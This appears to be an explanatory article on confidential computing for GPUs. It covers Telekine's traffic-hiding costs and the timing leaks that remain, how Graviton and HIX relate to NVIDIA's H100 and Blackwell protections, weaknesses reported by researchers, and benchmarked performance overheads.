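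Training a neural network suits Telekine better, because the GPU does a lot of work on each batch of images. Without protection, ResNet50 training used about 20 MB of images per second, and the schedule can carry about 33 MB per second to the GPU. The images fit within that limit only because Hunt and colleagues changed MXNet to send each colour value as one byte instead of a four-byte number. The original format would have needed about 81 MB per second.

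The table shows training time under Telekine as a multiple of unprotected training with a local GPU, for three image-recognition networks.

| Round trip | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 30 ms | 1.44 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| 50 ms | 1.62 | 1.30 | 2.09 |

Hunt and colleagues' main overhead figure for Telekine, 10% to 22%, is for a 10-millisecond round trip, which requires a data centre fairly close to the customer. They measured a 30-millisecond round trip between their own client and an Amazon cloud machine, and at that latency the overhead was 16% to 49%.

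With a 10-millisecond round trip, most of the overhead came from running the GPU remotely, which added 6% to 13%. Encryption added another 1 to 5 percentage points, and the fixed schedule another 3 to 6. Hiding the timing therefore added fairly little overhead once the application had moved to the customer's machine. Over a real connection between Austin and Dallas, with a 12-millisecond round trip, the total overhead was 8% to 23%.

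On one GPU, three graph algorithms took 18% to 29% longer with Telekine when run on a map of US roads. On two GPUs, the overhead for two of these algorithms rose to 38% and 41%. The GPUs exchange data after every step, and the prototype sends each exchange through the customer's machine. A direct link between the GPUs would be much faster, but it would need its own fixed schedule.

Telekine performs worst when a trained model has to answer one request at a time. On the simulated network, classifying a single image with ResNet50 took 273 milliseconds, 13.7 times as long as the 20 milliseconds for a customer who sent the image to an unprotected server. A batch of eight took about as long as one image, at 270 milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay came from communication. Larger batches spread this delay over more work, and the ratio fell to 1.67 for 64 images and 1.21 for 256.

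On the real connection to Dallas, a single image took 10 times as long with Telekine as without protection, while batches of 64 took 0% to 8% longer. The difference for batches was small partly because the unprotected server was also slower over this connection, taking 462 milliseconds to return 64 ResNet50 results, compared with 233 on the simulated network.

### What an observer can still learn

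An observer can still see how long the whole job takes. Telekine lets an application disguise this, for example by continuing to send dummies after the work is done, but does not require it. Hunt and colleagues left the choice to the customer because total time had revealed little in their own attack.

Later work on CPUs suggests more caution about total time. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) measured the total time that small image-recognition networks took in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. On one Intel processor, total time distinguished 43 of the 45 pairs of classes in the Cifar-10 dataset. They traced most of the leak to max pooling, which finds the largest value in each small window of the data. The number of times PyTorch's code updated its running maximum varied between images. A classifier trained on these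 times identified the class with 99.35% accuracy. However, each guess drew on 100 images of the same class, with 500 timings of each, while Hunt and colleagues' attacker had to judge from a single run. Total time may therefore be harmless for one image but still reveal a good deal about a customer who processes many similar images.

An observer can tell the type of work from its schedule. MXNet launches 512 kernels every 15 milliseconds and the graph algorithms launch 32, so the two are easy to tell apart. But all MXNet training jobs use the same schedule, so the traffic pattern does not reveal which network is being trained. A customer can hide the type of work too by using one general schedule for everything, but the programs then run more slowly.

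The launch and transfer streams can also interfere with each other inside the GPU. The transfer stream needs the GPU's processors to encrypt each block before copying it out. If the application's kernels are using all of them, encryption has to wait and the DMA transfer starts late, which reveals something about how long those kernels run. Hunt and colleagues did not see this in any of their tests and thought it would be hard to exploit, but they could not rule it out. They expected that closing the leak would require future GPUs that can give one stream strict priority over another or interrupt a running kernel.

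## How much of this research reached commercial GPUs?

NVIDIA's H100, generally available as a confidential GPU since February 2024, has many of the protections proposed for Graviton and, like HIX, relies on a driver inside a trusted environment. Nothing in NVIDIA's documentation resembles Telekine's fixed schedule. Microsoft and NVIDIA give different accounts of the design's origin, so it is unclear how much NVIDIA learned from the research.

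### Two accounts of the origin

In its profile of Stavros Volos, Graviton's lead author, Microsoft describes the project as a blueprint for secure accelerators that has informed NVIDIA's confidential computing features.

NVIDIA's engineers trace the idea of confidential computing on GPUs to copy protection for films, and they mention no academic design in their published history. Their GPUs could already reserve a region of memory for decoded video frames. A secured display engine could send those frames to the screen, but if any other engine read from the region and tried to write outside it, the attempt caused a fault. When confidential computing emerged, a few of the engineers asked whether a similar region could protect computation.

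Microsoft and NVIDIA worked together on confidential GPUs from 2020 to 2024, according to *Confidential Computing* (Fournet, 2024), a talk about Microsoft's research that lists Graviton and HIX among the earlier designs. Microsoft cites the Graviton paper as a source of the vision behind its collaboration with NVIDIA on the A100, the H100's predecessor. NVIDIA filed its patents on GPU confidential computing in 2021 and 2023, according to Gu and colleagues, after the joint work had begun.

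This makes some influence plausible, but it does not show which features, if any, NVIDIA took from Graviton. The designs' similarity is weak evidence, since any GPU that computes on plaintext under a hostile host needs a secret key, protected memory and a way to receive encrypted data. Some of the components also predate the collaboration. NVIDIA has authenticated its GPUs' firmware since the V100, launched in 2017, and its engineers built the A100's confidential mode from features already in the chip. A patent or design document citing Graviton would be much stronger evidence, but Microsoft's profile mentions neither.

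The link to Graviton is clearer at Graphcore, a British maker of AI accelerators. Vaswani and Volos, two of the three researchers who wrote the Graviton paper, helped to design trusted execution for Graphcore's processors, and Vaswani and colleagues published the work at a systems conference in 2023. A root of trust on the chip attests the accelerator and controls the trusted job, while encryption engines decrypt code and data as they arrive over PCIe. The customer's data is in plaintext only inside the accelerator, so the design needs no TEE on the host CPU. Graphcore included experimental support in a manufactured chip, and tests on a development board showed an overhead below 5% for training neural networks.

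### From the A100 to the H100

The A100's confidential mode, Ampere Protected Memory, sets aside a region of GPU memory that the host cannot read over MMIO. The driver runs in a CPU TEE. It checks the GPU's attestation report, agrees on a session key and puts encrypted data in ordinary host memory. A security microcontroller on the GPU then decrypts the data into the protected region. Microsoft offered virtual machines with up to four of these GPUs in a private preview.

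This mode kept data confidential but not code, and it did not guarantee the integrity of either. In the matrix example, an attacker might replace the multiplication kernel and corrupt C, but the replacement kernel could not copy A or B out of the protected region.

NVIDIA's engineers requested the hardware for full protection late in the H100's development. Each H100 has a unique key burned into the chip by NVIDIA and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU's driver runs in a confidential VM, a virtual machine that AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX protects from the host's operating system and hypervisor. The driver sets up session keys with the GPU and requests a signed report with up to 64 measurements of the firmware and configuration. A verifier compares these measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate. CUDA programs can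 run only after these checks.

Most of the H100's memory belongs to its protected region. One firewall blocks the CPU from this region and from most of the GPU's registers. Another blocks other GPUs connected over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Kernels cannot write outside the region, and copy engines can do so only if they encrypt the data.

Gu and colleagues tested the first firewall by reading the H100's 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, as a hostile host could. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA does not publish what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether those locations matter.

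To multiply matrices A and B on an H100, the program makes its usual CUDA calls. NVIDIA's software encrypts the matrices in the confidential VM and places them in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the GPU can reach. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into the protected region. The kernel then works on plaintext at full speed, and the product C returns encrypted through another bounce buffer. The H100's copy engines have their own AES hardware, whereas Graviton and HIX used GPU kernels for decryption.

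NVIDIA released the feature for early access in July 2023, almost five years after the Graviton paper. Honeycomb, which Mai and colleagues published the same year, avoids such a wait by checking software instead. It analyses each GPU program before loading it and rejects any it cannot show to be safe.

### The H100 beside Graviton and HIX

| | Graviton | HIX | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust on the GPU | Yes | No | Yes |
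| Data in GPU memory | Plaintext, on-package | Plaintext | Plaintext, on-package |
| What keeps the host out | GPU's PCIe controller and command processor | CPU and PCIe root complex | Firewalls on the GPU |
| Where the driver runs | Untrusted operating system | SGX enclave | Confidential VM |
| What decrypts incoming data | GPU kernel | GPU kernel | Copy engine |
| Who can share the GPU | Several customers, in separate contexts | Several customers, through one GPU enclave | One confidential VM at a time |

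Because the H100's driver is trusted, it can manage the page tables itself, and the GPU does not need Graviton's record of who owns each page. However, this design requires trust in a lot more software. HIX requires trust in the driver but not the operating system around it, while an H100 customer must trust both the driver and the operating system inside the confidential VM. An intruder who takes over that operating system can reach everything the customer sends to the GPU. The customer still does not have to trust the provider's operating system or hypervisor.

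Compatibility explains much of this choice. According to Fournet, the joint design had to run existing CUDA applications unchanged and let NVIDIA use the same driver code with and without confidential mode. A confidential VM can hold the whole software stack, which would be hard to fit into an SGX enclave.

NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes only modes that assign whole GPUs to one confidential VM. Customers therefore cannot share a confidential H100 as they could a Graviton GPU, even when their jobs are small. In return, the driver never has to keep two customers' pages apart. A reset wipes the GPU's memory and registers before the next customer receives it.

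### What the host can still see and change

Limiting each GPU to one customer also satisfies one of Telekine's requirements. NVIDIA disables the performance counters too, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers to prevent timing leaks. But a hostile host can time events with its own clock. Fournet notes that on Azure the hypervisor has to pass on the interrupt that marks the end of a DMA transfer, so it can see when transfers finish. The white paper mentions no dummy commands, fixed time slots or uniform message sizes for the H100 or its successors.

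Gu and colleagues found the link between a transfer's size and its duration in traffic between the driver and the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The researchers recommended making the handling time constant or adding random noise. They did not try to recover a customer's data from the timings, so it remains unclear whether an attack like the one on ResNet50 would work on an H100.

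They also found that the H100 leaves parts of its command queues unencrypted. The driver sends management commands to the GPU System Processor through these queues, which are in shared memory. NVIDIA encrypts the commands but not the headers or the read and write pointers. A hostile host can find the queue by searching memory for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. It can then follow the driver's activity and may be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the pointers. Graviton's running counter was meant to expose such interference.

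A similar weakness affects the clearing of GPU memory. The driver signs its commands to wipe freed pages, so the host cannot alter them unnoticed, but the completion signal is unprotected. Gu and colleagues could not check the path that carries customers' kernels and data, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

The confidential VM holds the session keys and the customer's data before it reaches the GPU, so physical attacks on CPU TEEs, such as TEE.fail (2025), can undermine the GPU's protection even if the GPU has no flaw.

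### Blackwell's links and memory

A large AI model may need several GPUs, which exchange data constantly. On H100 servers, Protected PCIe mode gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs and the four switches between them. This mode leaves traffic over NVLink, which connects the GPUs, unencrypted. NVIDIA says this improves performance, but an attacker who can tap those links could read the data.

Blackwell, the GPU generation that followed the H100's, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. Sources disagree on whether it also encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among the B100's improvements, and Asad and Grunseid also describe data in GPU memory as encrypted. NVIDIA's white paper confirms the NVLink encryption but describes no memory encryption feature. It does mention keys that encrypt and decrypt GPU memory, but that remark also covers the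 H100, whose memory NVIDIA's engineers say is unencrypted. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) describe the memory of the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, as firewalled and unencrypted. They cite the GPU's nearly unchanged speed in confidential mode as evidence, but fast encryption hardware could also explain it. Judging by NVIDIA's documentation, Blackwell still appears to depend on Graviton's assumption that on-package memory is too hard to probe.

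That assumption does not fit the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card that NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) includes among the GPUs with confidential computing. The card uses GDDR7 memory, the kind of separate chips that Yuan had warned an attacker could reach. Neither this post nor the white paper explains how NVIDIA protects these chips from physical probing.

Blackwell also lets several customers share a server's NVLink network. Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs at once on a B300 server, and each could see only its own two GPUs. However, the provider's software still configures the switches, and a customer's attestation evidence covers neither that software nor the routing tables it writes. HIX had addressed a similar problem on the PCIe bus by freezing and attesting the routing registers. For the next generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*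 describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### The cost on real hardware

Confidential mode barely slows computation inside the GPU. When Yin and Wang ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300, it took 0.12% longer in this mode. Most of the overhead comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, as it did in Graviton and HIX.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured the speed of two language models on one H100. Confidential mode reduced the output of Mistral-7B from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (word fragments) per second, or 15.0%, and that of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B from 994 to 820, or 17.5%. The paper reports these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, confidential figure. The average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for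 Qwen3.

Faster GPUs can lose a larger share of their speed. Yin and Wang found that bandwidth from the CPU to the GPU fell from about 55 GB/s to 10 GB/s on an H200, a later GPU of the H100's generation, and from about 55 GB/s to 11 GB/s on a B300. The B300 finishes its calculations sooner, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. It lost 13.0% to 27.6% of its throughput in four high-load tests of language models, but only 1.1% when requests arrived at a low, fixed rate.

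Much of this loss comes from software written for ordinary GPUs. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, normally saves time by overlapping data copies with other work. In confidential mode the copies run one at a time, so trying to overlap them wastes time. In one test, turning that feature off recovered 57% of the lost throughput.

Launching a kernel also takes longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per launch on a B200, compared with 3.45 with the mode off. Launch overhead also slowed programs that launch many short kernels under Graviton. NVIDIA's software can record a sequence of launches as a CUDA graph and submit them together. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long with separate launches, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph.

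With this and other tuning, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1.5% for a language model on four B200s and 3% on eight. Standard software in unsuitable configurations lost 30% to 40%. NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% in its own tests on B300s, also with optimized software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing. Their low figures apply to customers who can tune their software in the same way.

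Training on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer in two tests, and 24% longer in a third that used a less precise number format. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to NVLink encryption, which software cannot avoid.

A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), could reduce the overhead of transfers between the CPU and the GPU. It lets a trusted GPU read and write a confidential VM's memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link, so data no longer has to pass through bounce buffers. NVIDIA's white paper describes this option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, the first Linux support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication arrived in February 2026. In June, however, Asad and Grunseid reported that the hardware and driver support they needed was not yet shipping for their B200 system.
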